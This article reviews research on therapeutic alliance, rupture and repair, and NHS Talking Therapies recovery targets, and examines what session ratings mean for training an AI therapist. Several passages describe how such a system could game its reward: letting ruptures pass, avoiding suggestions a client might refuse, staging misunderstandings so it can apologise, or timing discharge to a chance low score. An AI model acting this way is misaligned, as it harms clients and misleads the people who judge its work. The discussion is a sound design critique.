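Ana's anxiety averages 5 after her two better sessions and 5 after her two worse ones. Ben and Cara also have the same average anxiety after their better and worse sessions, so *b* is zero. A clinic that pooled all twelve pairs of scores would still find a correlation of −.93 between alliance and anxiety. Ana differs from Cara in some lasting way that affects both scores, and there is no evidence in the table that a better session would make Cara less anxious.

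*Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* calls the lasting differences "trait-like" and the ups and downs around them "state-like", and uses a model that estimates them separately. Ordinary cross-lagged models do not separate the two, so a difference like the one between Ana and Cara can look like an effect of one session on the next.

Subtracting averages removes the influence of anything that stays the same throughout the study, such as a client's trusting nature or a therapist's talent, but not of causes that change from week to week. Suppose the client with contamination fears touches the door handle on Monday, doesn't wash, and goes home proud. The alliance rating that day is higher than usual, and so is the chance of a good week. This would appear in the model as an effect of the alliance, although the exposure may have produced both.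 Starting a new medication could have a similar effect. Clients also fill in both forms themselves, so a general sense that life is improving could raise one score and then improve the other.

### The first seven sessions

The largest analysis of this kind is *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020). Earlier studies had used different statistics, which made their results hard to combine, so the team obtained the original data or asked the researchers who held it to run the same code. The analysis covered sessions one to seven in 17 datasets, with 5,350 participants from nine countries.

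When a patient's alliance was one standard deviation above that patient's usual level, symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval 0.038 to 0.092). When symptoms at the start of a session were one standard deviation higher than usual, the alliance rating at the end of that session was 0.148 standard deviations lower (0.081 to 0.215).

These effects are small. If a client's GAD-7 score varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 3 points, an unusually good session predicts a score about 0.2 points lower the next week. Small gains could add up if a better alliance reduces symptoms and fewer symptoms improve the alliance, which Flückiger and colleagues call an upward spiral. However, the alliance predicted later symptoms less well in clients with more severe symptoms and in those who generally rated the alliance lower. A developer therefore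 can't assume that better ratings would help these clients most, even though they have the most room for improvement.

The estimated effect of symptoms on the alliance is about twice as large as the effect of the alliance on symptoms, but the two can't be compared directly because they cover different lengths of time. The first covers about 50 minutes, from the start of a session to its end, while the second covers a week, during which part of the alliance may fade. In a study of panic disorder that Flückiger and colleagues cite, patients rated the alliance before and after each session, and their ratings rose during sessions and fell between them.

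The results also varied considerably among the 17 studies, and the type of therapy didn't explain the variation. The team excluded another dataset because its estimates were up to eight standard deviations from the average.

### Longer therapies and therapies for trauma

A German study avoids the problem of unequal intervals. Volz, Jennissen and colleagues (2021), in *Intraindividual dynamics between alliance and symptom severity in long-term psychotherapy*, followed 650 outpatients who had up to 100 weekly sessions and completed measures of the alliance and symptoms at every fifth one. Their model treats time as continuous, so it can estimate the effect of each on the other over any interval. Both effects were strongest over about 40 sessions. At that shared interval, the effect of symptoms on the alliance (−.47) was still larger than the effect of the alliance on symptoms (−.19).

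Beierl and colleagues studied 230 patients receiving cognitive therapy for PTSD in routine care. Patients and therapists separately rated the alliance after the first, third and fifth sessions. A research assistant gave patients the form, and therapists did not see the answers. Patients' ratings did not predict their symptoms two sessions later, nor did symptoms predict patients' later ratings. Therapists' ratings and patients' symptoms weakly predicted each other, perhaps because therapists judge the relationship partly by whether the work is going well.

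| Study and who rated the alliance | Alliance to later symptoms | Symptoms to later alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Flückiger and colleagues, patients, sessions 1 to 7 | −.065 | −.148 |
| Volz and colleagues, patients, over about 40 sessions | −.19 | −.47 |
| Beierl and colleagues, patients | −.06 (could be due to chance) | −.05 (could be due to chance) |
| Beierl and colleagues, therapists | −.13 | −.12 |

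The rows use different intervals and models, so the sizes are easier to compare across a row than down a column.

Yet in the same PTSD study, patients who rated the alliance higher after the first session had fewer symptoms at the end of treatment, even after the researchers adjusted for initial PTSD severity. A first rating may therefore help identify which patients will do well, while later changes in the rating are of little use for predicting the next two weeks. The study could have missed a small effect, because only 105 of the 230 patients had an alliance rating after the fifth session. It also used an ordinary cross-lagged model, so lasting differences between patients may have contributed to the therapists' results.

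In *Working Alliance in Exposure-Based Treatments of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, Oprel, Hoeboer and colleagues (2024) expected a better alliance to lead to improvement in 138 adults with PTSD from childhood abuse, who had one of three forms of prolonged exposure. A better alliance did not significantly predict a larger fall in symptoms afterwards. In the two forms with weekly sessions, a larger fall in symptoms did predict a better alliance afterwards. The researchers couldn't separate within-person effects from differences between patients. However, among patients who had eight sessions of skills training before exposure, those with a stronger early alliance had fewer symptoms later, as the researchers had expected (r = −.52). The other two groups showed no clear link.

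A recent trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, found the opposite order. It followed 86 people who received written feedback from either an AI or a human. A stronger alliance in one phase of treatment predicted less social anxiety in the next, but anxiety did not predict the later alliance. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and their model compares people with each other, so differences between people like Ana and Cara could produce the same result.

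In OCD, the alliance is only weakly linked to symptoms, and the direction of the link is unknown. Strappini and colleagues found 13 studies with 897 patients, but only six reported enough data to combine. A better alliance went with slightly fewer symptoms after treatment, with a correlation of roughly −.16 (95% confidence interval −.25 to −.06), or about 2% of the variation. Most of the studies related a single early or midway alliance rating to the outcome, which can't show whether the alliance or the improvement came first. One of the 13 found a link among patients who had exposure therapy but not among those who learned to manage stress. If that result holds up, the alliance may matter most when a therapist has to ask patients to do something difficult.

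### Using random assignment to study the alliance

An experiment could settle the matter, but researchers can't ethically assign people to a therapist they will distrust. In *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015) tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the treatment people get and affects their outcome only by doing so. They used a trial that randomly assigned 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis to routine care alone or to routine care plus either cognitive behavioral therapy or supportive counseling. Both therapies usually involved six weekly sessions and two boosters. Their results were similar, so the researchers combined the two therapy groups.

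Random assignment to therapy is enough to estimate the effect of therapy as a whole, but not the role of the alliance. To estimate that role, the researchers used characteristics recorded before treatment, such as people's years of education and how long their psychosis had gone untreated, that helped predict how many sessions they would attend and what alliance they would form. They then compared the effect of offering therapy among people who differed in these characteristics.

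As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose people who get help quickly tend to form an alliance of 6 on a scale from 0 to 7, people who get help late tend to form one of 4, and everyone offered therapy attends five sessions. Among people who get help quickly, those offered therapy end up with symptom scores 10 points lower than those who have routine care. Among people who get help late, therapy makes no difference. Each session therefore lowers symptom scores by 2 points at an alliance of 6 and has no effect at 4, so each extra point of alliance adds 1 point to the effect of a session. People who get help quickly might have recovered better anyway, but this doesn't distort the estimate, because they are compared with people who also got help quickly but had routine care.

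In the real data, each additional session lowered symptoms 18 months later by 2.91 points at the best possible alliance (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 4.91). At the worst possible alliance, each session raised them by 7.74 points (1.03 to 14.45). If the effect changes linearly between those two estimates, sessions start to help at an alliance score of about 5.1 out of 7.

Goldsmith and colleagues conclude that a good alliance causes improvement and that therapists shouldn't persist when the alliance is poor. Their conclusion assumes that education, untreated illness and other baseline characteristics change the benefit of therapy only through attendance and the alliance, which nobody can fully check. Someone who has been ill for years might find it harder to concentrate on therapy, however much they like the therapist. The estimated effect of the alliance would then wrongly include the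 effect of that difficulty.

The estimate of harm is especially doubtful. By this estimate, eight sessions at the worst alliance would add about 62 points to a person's symptom score, while therapy as a whole lowered scores by only about 6 points compared with routine care. The estimate depends on the assumption that each point of alliance changes the value of a session by the same amount, and probably few people rated the alliance near zero. Alliance scores were also missing for 45% of those offered therapy. The analysis is a reason to take a poor alliance seriously, but the size of the harm remains very uncertain.

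### What happens to ratings when exposure begins

If clients resent discomfort, their alliance ratings should fall when a therapist introduces exposure. Kendall and colleagues tested this in *In-session exposure tasks and therapeutic alliance across the treatment of childhood anxiety* (2009). They randomly assigned 86 anxious children to two family treatments. The 47 children in cognitive behavioral therapy did exposure tasks from session 9 to session 16. The other 39 received education, support and attention without exposure. Therapists, children, mothers and fathers all rated the alliance.

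The alliance grew quickly at first and more slowly later in both treatments, and the researchers found no rupture when exposure began. Without the comparison group, the slower growth in the second half of treatment might have looked like a reaction to exposure. But the therapists had eight sessions to prepare the children, and a few children could have been angry about the tasks without changing the average much.

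The Dutch trial suggests that adults don't need such a long preparation. In Oprel and colleagues' study, one group of patients started with eight sessions of skills training, while the other two groups went straight into prolonged exposure, either weekly or three times a week with two alternating therapists. The alliance was good by the second session and rose by about 2 points between assessments, on a scale from 12 to 84. Neither its level at the second session nor its growth differed significantly between the groups, even though many therapists would expect people abused as children to need longer to build trust.

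Other studies had similar results. Alliance ratings rose among the 39 young people whom Grass and colleagues followed through trauma therapy. Grass and colleagues also cite a study of adolescents with PTSD after sexual abuse, in which patients rated the alliance higher in exposure-based treatment than in client-centered therapy, which is gentler. Dunning and colleagues conclude that research has generally not supported the fear that exposure damages the alliance. They add that fewer families drop out of exposure-based therapy for childhood OCD than out of other treatments.

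Clients therefore seem to rate uncomfortable sessions less harshly than many people assume. They could even rate exposure more highly if they see its purpose and begin to improve. These findings are limited in how far they apply to an AI therapist, because the therapists in these studies had trained in the treatments, and prolonged exposure includes an explanation of why the task should help. Users might respond very differently to a program that surprised them with a frightening exercise.

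The timing of the ratings also differs from that of chatbot ratings. The Dutch patients rated the alliance in the waiting room before a later session, when they had had time to calm down and perhaps to notice a benefit. No clients in these studies were asked to rate a single request while they were still afraid, as chatbot users can do with a thumbs-up button. A person could rate exposure well as a whole and still give 2 out of 5 to the reply in which the chatbot declined to say whether the door handle was safe.

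Low ratings early in treatment still deserve attention. In the Dutch trial, each additional point on the alliance scale at the second session lowered the odds of dropping out by about 5%. Ratings at the fifth session did not predict who would drop out.

### When a rating reflects earlier improvement

If improvement raises ratings, then a session rating contains some information about recovery, which is better than a pure measure of comfort. The difficulty is that the credit may go to the wrong session. Suppose, for illustration, that a client's ratings follow this rule:

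session rating = 30 + 0.5 × (points of improvement so far) + 2 if the session was comfortable

In the third session, the client does an uncomfortable exposure and has not yet improved, so the rating is 30. The exposure works, and by the eighth session the client's GAD-7 score has fallen by 8 points. The client and the program spend that session chatting pleasantly about a holiday, and the rating is 36. Myopic training would give the chat 6 more points than the exposure, even though the exposure produced 4 of those points.

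A developer could try to correct for this by subtracting the part of the rating that the client's current symptoms predict. That would remove the 4 points for improvement and leave the 2 for comfort, so training would still favor the chat.

Crediting each session with the ratings that follow it would work better. The exposure would then be credited with a 2-point drop in the third session's rating, a 4-point rise in the eighth's, and probably some rise in the sessions between. But anything else the program did before the client improved would also get credit, as would sessions with clients who were going to recover anyway. To find out which sessions helped, the developer would need to randomly vary what the program does among similar clients. Symptoms would then measure the result more directly than ratings that only partly reflect them.

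## Observer-coded sessions: alliance ruptures and repair

A session rating reduces fifty minutes to one number. To find out what happened during the session, researchers record it and train observers, called coders, to label what the client and therapist do. Much of this research concerns ruptures, or strains in the alliance, which clients don't always report.

### Withdrawal and confrontation

The psychologists Jeremy Safran and J. Christopher Muran distinguish between two kinds of rupture, withdrawal and confrontation. Muran (2019), in *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher*, relates them to the needs to assert oneself and to stay connected to other people, which can conflict. A client who withdraws moves away from the therapist, or gives up their own wishes to avoid conflict. A client who confronts moves against the therapist by criticizing or trying to control them.

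Suppose a therapist asks the client with contamination fears to touch the clinic's door handle and not wash until bedtime. A withdrawal might sound like this:

"Sure, whatever you think is best," the client says, and starts describing a delay on the train.

"So you'll try it today?"

"Yes, fine. Anyway, we sat outside the station for an hour."

A confrontation is harder to miss:

"You've had me doing this for a month and I'm no better. Do you even have a plan?"

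"The plan is to keep going with the exercises."

"That's your answer to everything."

Coders look for signs of withdrawal, such as very short answers, abstract talk, changes of subject, deference and hopeless self-criticism. They also look for signs of confrontation, such as rejecting the therapist's suggestions or complaining about the therapy. Therapists can withdraw or confront too, as the defensive answer about the plan suggests. Safran and Muran think the client and therapist create a rupture together.

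### How a therapist repairs a rupture

The therapist first has to notice the rupture. Here, the possible signs were that the client agreed to a frightening task very quickly and then talked about trains. In *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World*, Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag (2022) also advise therapists to pay attention to their own feelings, since boredom or anxiety may be a sign that something has gone wrong.

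Next the therapist names the problem without accusing the client: "You agreed very quickly, and I wonder if I was pushing you." The client says it's fine. Clients often avoid the subject at this point because they fear the therapist's reaction, so exploring a rupture can include asking about that fear. Eventually the client says, "I don't see why it has to be all day, but I didn't want to be difficult."

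The therapist then acknowledges their own part by saying, "I set that target without asking you, and I should have explained it." *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists taking at least partial responsibility as a core repair strategy.

Muran and colleagues describe three ways to renegotiate a therapy task. The therapist can change the exercise without discussion, ask what is getting in the way and agree on an alternative, or explain the reason for the original exercise and return to it. But a therapist who makes an exposure easier whenever a client with OCD hesitates is accommodating the disorder, even if the client feels better understood.

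When the task isn't the main problem, the therapist keeps exploring until the underlying need is clear. A withdrawn client may move from vague agreement to a direct statement such as "This isn't helping me." An angry client may move from criticism to admitting that it hurts when the therapist doesn't seem to listen.

Evidence for this sequence comes from a few closely studied cases. Safran and Muran based their original model of exploring a rupture on 16 sessions from eight cases. *Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair* (2022) examined two sessions from each of six courses of cognitive behavioral therapy and found some support for many of the proposed steps, but less for their order. In a survey by Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), experts generally rated techniques aimed at change, such as pointing out patterns in a client's thinking, as less effective during a rupture but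 effective in later sessions.

### Three ways to find ruptures

For *Session-to-Session Effects of Alliance Ruptures in Outpatient CBT* (2018), Rubel, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues asked 1,210 patients and their 147 therapists after each session whether they had experienced any tension, misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement with each other.

Another method is to look for a drop in a client's alliance ratings. Some studies count any drop from the previous session, while others require a drop of one point or one standard deviation.

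The third method uses trained observers. In the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS), coders watch a session in five-minute segments and score ruptures from 1 (none) to 5 (very significant). According to *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy*, a 3 is a clear, textbook rupture. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) describes a study that applied an older coding system to transcripts of 151 sessions with five patients, who had also reported ruptures themselves.

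| Method | Sample | How often it found ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clients | Rubel and colleagues, 38,994 sessions | 8.5% of sessions |
| Asking therapists | The same 38,994 sessions | 34.4% of sessions |
| Asking clients | Five patients, 151 sessions | 42% of sessions |
| Coding transcripts | The same 151 sessions | 77% of sessions |
| Finding falls in alliance ratings | Six studies reviewed by Muran | 25–68% of clients |
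| Coding with the 3RS | Research reviewed by Muran | Withdrawal in 100% of sessions, confrontation in 91% |

Observers find more ruptures than clients do, and often in different sessions. The five patients' reports were not significantly associated with the observers' codes. In *Comparing two methods of identifying alliance rupture events*, Coutinho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2014) compared the 3RS with falls in Working Alliance Inventory scores over 201 sessions, and the observers again found more ruptures. A rating at the end of a session can easily miss a rupture that the client and therapist have already repaired.

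Clients and therapists agree better with each other. Zilcha-Mano, Eubanks and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Agree We Just Had a Rupture?*, followed 162 client-therapist pairs through up to 30 weekly sessions. The two sets of rupture ratings tended to rise and fall together, although therapists reported more ruptures. The difference was larger among therapists trained to look for ruptures, so therapists may be able to learn to notice them. But the therapy they practiced also involved discussing the relationship, which could itself have produced more tension to report.

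Coders usually agree well with each other, but only after considerable training. In *Pattern formation, ruptures, and repairs in treatments of personality disorders*, two coders trained for about 50 hours and reached agreement of 0.84 on withdrawal and 0.69 on confrontation, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in *A topological data analysis method for revealing dynamic changes in psychotherapy microprocesses*, where coders rated 30-second segments. It was 0.50 for withdrawal and 0.60 for confrontation, though measured with a different statistic.

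Agreement among coders doesn't show that their findings are important. If every session contains a withdrawal, the presence of one can't distinguish good sessions from bad ones, and some changes of subject coded as withdrawals may be ordinary conversation. Muran reports that, in studies using the two main coding systems, only confrontation as coded with the 3RS predicted outcome.

### The client who doesn't want to disappoint

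Withdrawal is the more serious problem for anyone who relies on session ratings. A client who hides a complaint to keep the therapist happy has the same reason to hide it on the rating form, whereas one who complains aloud may well give a low score. Safran and colleagues suggest that clients may underreport ruptures because they are unaware of them or uncomfortable admitting them.

Safran and colleagues describe Liz, a 26-year-old with a history of depression and of relationships with domineering men. Therapy seemed to be going reasonably well, but her therapist noticed he was asking more and more questions to keep the conversation running smoothly. He began to doubt that she was emotionally engaged in what she was saying. When he told her about the questions, she asked what he thought. He observed that each was asking the other to take the lead, and she explained, "You're the doctor."

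Liz needed to know exactly what the therapist wanted so that she wouldn't disappoint him. In the next session, she talked about doing the same with men, submitting to them and then resenting it. A client like Liz might also try to work out what session rating her therapist hoped for.

Muran cites a study in which patients who tended to be too friendly and submissive rated the early alliance higher, and asks whether such ratings measure alliance or compliance. The result fits either explanation, because friendly people may really form better alliances. Reese's experiment also found no sign that clients who try to make a good impression give higher scores.

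### Repair and recovery

In 2018, Catherine Eubanks, Muran and Safran published a meta-analysis of rupture repair and outcome. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), a chapter based on it, reports a correlation of .29 between the two across 11 studies with 1,314 patients (95% confidence interval .10 to .47). Patients whose ruptures were repaired tended to do better than patients whose ruptures were not.

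Repair may not have caused the difference. A client who can say "I felt criticized" may be less ill, or better at settling disagreements, than one who can't. In many studies, researchers also infer repair when an alliance rating falls and then recovers. But symptom improvement raises alliance ratings too, so a client who starts to get better could appear to have repaired a rupture that nobody discussed. An unusually low rating is also likely to be followed by a higher one by chance. Coders avoid part of this problem because they can check whether a repair conversation took place and what the client did next, but they can't show what would have happened without that conversation.

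Training therapists in repair is a better test of whether repair improves outcomes, if researchers assign the training at random. The 2019 chapter combined six studies that compared therapists who had this training with a control group. The correlation between training and patient outcomes was only .11 (95% confidence interval −.09 to .30), which could be due to chance. Training appeared to work better in brief treatments, when it was closer to cognitive behavioral therapy, and when fewer patients had personality disorders. The 2011 article had reported a much larger figure of .65, but that measured how much patients improved from the start to the end of therapy, and they might have improved just as much with untrained therapists.

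Alliance training seems to change what happens in sessions. Muran describes a trial in which therapists providing cognitive behavioral therapy began the training after either eight or 16 sessions with a patient. The staggered start helped the researchers separate the effect of training from changes that come with time. After training, therapists were less critical and controlling, and patients were less appeasing and dependent. A less appeasing patient might give lower ratings even though the therapy had improved.

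### Is a repaired rupture better than no rupture?

Some accounts of the 2018 meta-analysis also suggest that clients do better after a repaired rupture than with no rupture. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* states that therapy with repaired ruptures has been linked to better outcomes than therapy with unrepaired ruptures or without ruptures. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) calls the idea an "intriguing possibility" and warns that the link may not be causal. However, the 2019 chapter's abstract mentions only the comparison with unrepaired ruptures.

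A comparison group that combines clients who had no ruptures with clients whose ruptures went unrepaired can't show that repairing a rupture is better than never having one. In a hypothetical example, clients improve by 10 points after repaired ruptures, 10 points with no ruptures, and 4 points after unrepaired ruptures. If the comparison group is split evenly between the last two, its average improvement is 7 points. Repair then appears to add 3 points, even though clients with repaired ruptures did no better than clients with none.

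Rubel and colleagues provide a more direct test by comparing each patient's sessions with one another. In the session after a rupture, symptoms were slightly worse (standardized estimates of 0.06 for patient-reported ruptures and 0.04 for therapist-reported ones) and the alliance was weaker. Neither outcome depended on how fully patients felt the rupture had been resolved by the end of the session in which it occurred. Patients who generally reported more complete repairs had somewhat worse symptoms at the end of treatment, after adjustment for their initial symptoms.

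These results count against a quick benefit from repair, but not against a slower one. A useful repair may take several sessions, and patients rated 49% of their ruptures as not resolved at all by the end of the session. The therapy also doesn't treat repair as a main cause of change, and the analysis of repair left out ruptures that patients didn't report. Encouragingly for therapists who notice ruptures, the alliance fell less by the end of the next session when both patient and therapist had noticed the rupture than when only one had.

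*Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, found that more or stronger ruptures were associated with worse outcomes (r = −.21). It included only four studies with 301 clients, and 12 of its 18 results came from a single study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. It did not test repair. It does not support the idea that therapists should welcome ruptures for their own sake. The evidence so far best fits the modest claim that when a rupture happens, repairing it is probably better than leaving it.

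Some clients may need rupture repair more than others. In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) propose assessing how each patient handles ruptures in other relationships, then deciding whether to make repair the main treatment, add it to another treatment, or leave it out. They acknowledge that the proposal still needs testing.

### The cost of a dip

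Here are two ways therapy could go with the client who said "Sure, whatever you think is best." In one, the therapist lets the remark pass, and the client keeps agreeing to exercises but not doing them. In the other, the therapist raises the problem in the fifth session. The client admits to finding the exercises pointless, leaves upset, and starts doing them two weeks later. The Session Rating Scale scores below are invented.

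| Session | Therapist lets it pass | Therapist raises the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 | 38 |
| 5 | 38 | 31 |
| 6 | 38 | 36 |
| 7 | 38 | 38 |
| 8 | 38 | 39 |
| Total | 190 | 182 |

An AI therapist rewarded for each session separately would lose 7 points in session five and learn to let such remarks pass. Crediting it with later ratings too would not be enough, because the smooth version is still 8 points ahead in total after session eight. The deferential client's ratings started near the top of the scale, so an honest alliance has almost no room to score higher. If the ratings stayed at 39 with the repair and 38 without it, the repaired version would need another eight sessions to catch up.

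A developer could try to detect ruptures from behavior instead. *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy* links withdrawal to increased pauses in speech, and a program could look for similar signs without asking the client for a score. But if these signs were part of the reward, a program could avoid penalties for ruptures by never suggesting anything a client might refuse, or collect rewards for repairs by misunderstanding clients and then apologizing. As with ratings, it would be safer to use the signs only to prompt a question, such as whether the client really wants to do the exercise.

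## Service records: recovery targets in NHS Talking Therapies

Session ratings and observers' codes describe what happens during therapy, but England's National Health Service (NHS) judges its talking-therapy services mainly by symptoms, which it measures in more patients than any trial could.

NHS Talking Therapies treats adults with depression and anxiety disorders. It started in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) and took its present name in 2023. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, updated 2024) reports that the program saw 1.24 million people in 2022–23 and gave about 664,000 of them a course of treatment. Many people with milder problems begin with guided self-help and move up to a full therapy if that isn't enough. People with PTSD or social anxiety disorder should go straight to a full therapy.

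Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire at every session, usually before it begins. Therapists and their supervisors use the scores to plan treatment. NHS England also collects the scores every month, publishes the results for each area and compares them with national targets, so patients' answers affect both their own care and how successful the service looks.

### Who counts as recovered

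NHS Talking Therapies considers a patient ill enough to be a clinical case, or "at caseness", if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, 8 or more on the GAD-7, or both. A patient counts as recovered if they started at caseness and both of their final scores are below these cutoffs.

A patient can cross a cutoff with only a small change in score, so the program also measures reliable change, which is change too large to attribute to measurement error. The threshold is 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. Patients have reliably improved if at least one score fell by its threshold or more and neither rose by that much. Patients who have both recovered and reliably improved are counted as reliably recovered.

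Here is how the rules apply to four invented clients:

| Client | PHQ-9, first and last | GAD-7, first and last | Recovered | Reliably improved | Reliably recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 10, 9 | 6, 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Ela | 22, 12 | 15, 9 | No | Yes | No |
| Femi | 16, 7 | 12, 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grace | 10, 9 | 2, 7 | Yes | No | No |

Dan counts as recovered, although his one-point fall could easily be chance. Ela may feel that treatment has changed her life, but she does not count as recovered because her scores are still above both cutoffs. Grace's anxiety rose by 5 points, which the program classes as reliable deterioration, yet she also counts as recovered because both of her final scores are just below the cutoffs.

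### The targets and the latest figures

The original target was for half of the people who completed treatment to recover. The Health Foundation's *IAPT and targets* (2015) gives the recovery rate in early 2015 as 45.4%. In 20 areas at least 60% of patients recovered, and in 14 areas fewer than 30% did. The national rate first reached 50% in January 2017.

NHS England now sets its targets for reliable recovery and reliable improvement. NHS Providers' *On the day briefing* (2025) explains that they rose from 48% and 67% to 51% and 69%. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* expects services to reach the new figures by the end of the 2026/27 financial year, and 53% and 71% two years later. (The program's service standards list 51% and 69% but also still show 50% and 68%.)

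For the older measure, NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance December 2025* (2026) sets out the calculation in full:

recovery rate = recovered / (finished a course − not at caseness at the start) × 100

23,613 / (50,951 − 2,381) × 100 = 48.6%

The formula subtracts the 2,381 because people who were never above a cutoff can't drop below it. The figures count referrals, so someone who has two courses of treatment appears twice.

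In the same month 22,262 referrals (45.8%) reliably recovered. That is 1,351 fewer than the number that recovered, so only about 6% of recoveries were like Dan's or Grace's. Outcomes like Ela's were much more common. A total of 33,897 referrals reliably improved, 11,635 more than reliably recovered. Up to 2,381 of those 11,635 may have started below the cutoffs, so at least 9,254 reliably improved but were still cases at the end.

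NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance August 2026* (2026) has the newest figures. Of the 51,269 referrals that completed a course of treatment, 67.8% reliably improved, and the reliable recovery rate was 47.5%. Both are below the targets for March 2027.

### Who is in the denominator

The recovery calculation excludes most referrals. The table uses figures from NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026).

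| Referrals in June 2026 | Number | Share of all that ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ended for any reason | 160,175 | 100% |
| Finished a course of treatment | 58,029 | 36.2% |
| Finished a course and started at caseness | 55,518 | 34.7% |
| Reliably recovered | 26,698 | 16.7% |

The official rate of 48.1% is the last number divided by the one above it. Using the 16.7% instead would be unfair, because the first row includes people who never attended and people who needed something else, such as debt advice.

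The recovery rate includes some people who drop out, although critics often say it leaves them out. It covers patients who "finished a course", which means they attended at least two treatment sessions before discharge, whatever their reason for leaving. Someone who gives up after the second session is in the denominator, and their last available score determines whether they count as recovered. If there is no final score, they count as not recovered. Someone who attends only one session is left out, even if they stopped coming because they disliked the therapist.

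These single sessions are common. Michael Scott, a psychologist and critic of the program, obtained unpublished figures through a freedom of information request. *'Thanks, but no thanks'* (Scott, 2024) reports that 45% of people do not complete treatment. About one person attends only once for every two who attend more than once, although the ratio varies by disorder.

Suppose 200 people attend at least twice and 100 of them recover, while another 100 people attend only once. The official rate is 50%, because it leaves out those who attended once. If 30 of them recovered, the rate for everyone would be 43%, and if none did, it would be 33%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because people who attend once have no later score to compare with their first.

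Some of these people got what they needed. The program regards an assessment with simple advice as a valid service, and for a very mild problem it may be enough. But when therapists complained in PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* that the official rate leaves out dropouts, the NHS replied that most people who don't complete a course have more serious mental health problems. If so, the rate covers a group with better prospects than the people who asked for help.

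### Reports of manipulation

Elizabeth Cotton, a psychotherapist and researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, surveyed 650 IAPT workers in 2019. According to the British Sociological Association (2021), 41% said they had been asked to manipulate data on patients' progress. Workers said managers encouraged them to coach patients toward positive answers and to repeat questionnaires until the answers improved. One reported being advised to fill in forms for patients.

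Cotton describes the survey as online in her article for The Conversation, *Mental health services in England are being Uberised*. Neither account explains how she recruited the respondents, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. The 41% includes anyone who was asked to manipulate data at some point, whether once in ten years or every week, and some of them presumably refused. The survey is good evidence that there were more than a few such requests, but it can't show how much they changed the national rate.

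A service close to its target could meet it with a small amount of manipulation. In December 2025 the national reliable recovery rate was 2.2 percentage points below the 48% target then in force, so changing the result for about one eligible referral in 46 would have closed the gap. The program published a figure below its target, which suggests that any manipulation was not enough to guarantee meeting it.

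The table separates methods that workers say managers have asked them to use from methods that the rules merely make possible.

| Way to raise the rate without better therapy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fill in the questionnaire for the client | Reported in Cotton's survey |
| Coach the client, or repeat the questionnaire until the score improves | Reported in Cotton's survey |
| Leave out the questionnaire on the client's particular disorder | Reported in Cotton's survey |
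| Treat people with milder problems | Possible; NHS England warns against it |
| Discharge clients as soon as they cross the cutoff | Possible; NHS England warns against it |
| Discharge unpromising clients after one session | Possible under the counting rules |

Even the reported methods rest on workers' anonymous accounts, not on an audit of records.

A service could raise its recovery rate by choosing milder cases, because severity at the first assessment strongly influences who recovers, as an IAPT therapist writes in the National Elf Service's *Personality disorders IAPT treatment and recovery from depression and anxiety*. If 60% of a service's mild cases and 35% of its severe cases recover, its overall rate with equal numbers of each is 47.5%. Changing the mix to 70% mild cases raises the rate to 52.5% without improving anyone's treatment.

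Early discharge can lead a service to count random variation as recovery. Suppose a client starts with a PHQ-9 score of 12, and weekly scores vary around an average of 11 throughout treatment, with a standard deviation of 2, while anxiety stays low. The client has about a 23% chance of scoring 9 or less in any one week. If the service discharges the client at the first such score, the chance of a "recovery" within eight weeks is about 87%. The chance of a reliable recovery in that time is only about 9%, because it requires a score of 6 or less. An AI therapist that could decide when treatment ended might learn to time discharge this way.

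Targets can also distort waiting times. The program aims for 75% of patients to have a first appointment within six weeks, and PoliticsHome reports that 91.1% did in 2021/22. Patients waited an average of 21 days for that appointment and another 50 days for the second. Staff shortages could explain the longer second wait, but a service under pressure also has a reason to offer a quick first appointment and then put people on another waiting list. NHS England warns services not to do this and now publishes the wait between the first two sessions.

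### When avoidance improves the score

Honest answers can also mislead, because a person with agoraphobia who never leaves the house may have little to be anxious about from day to day. NHS England acknowledges that such people can be severely disabled and still score below the cutoffs on the GAD-7 and PHQ-9. If they overcame their fear and started taking the bus, their improvement would not count towards the recovery rate. A therapist who helped an anxious person avoid more situations might even lower that person's score.

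For this reason the program recommends a questionnaire specific to the disorder. The one for PTSD covers both intrusive memories and avoidance of reminders. If the memories become less frequent, the therapist should check whether the patient is recovering or just avoiding more, which the separate answers show more clearly than the total score. If the patient is avoiding more, the therapist should spend the next few sessions on the avoidance.

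Questionnaires specific to a disorder can also prevent early discharge. NHS England describes a trial of treatment for social anxiety disorder in which most patients were below the cutoffs on the GAD-7 and PHQ-9 by the midpoint. They showed a high recovery rate on the social anxiety questionnaire and a marked reduction in disability only after the full course.

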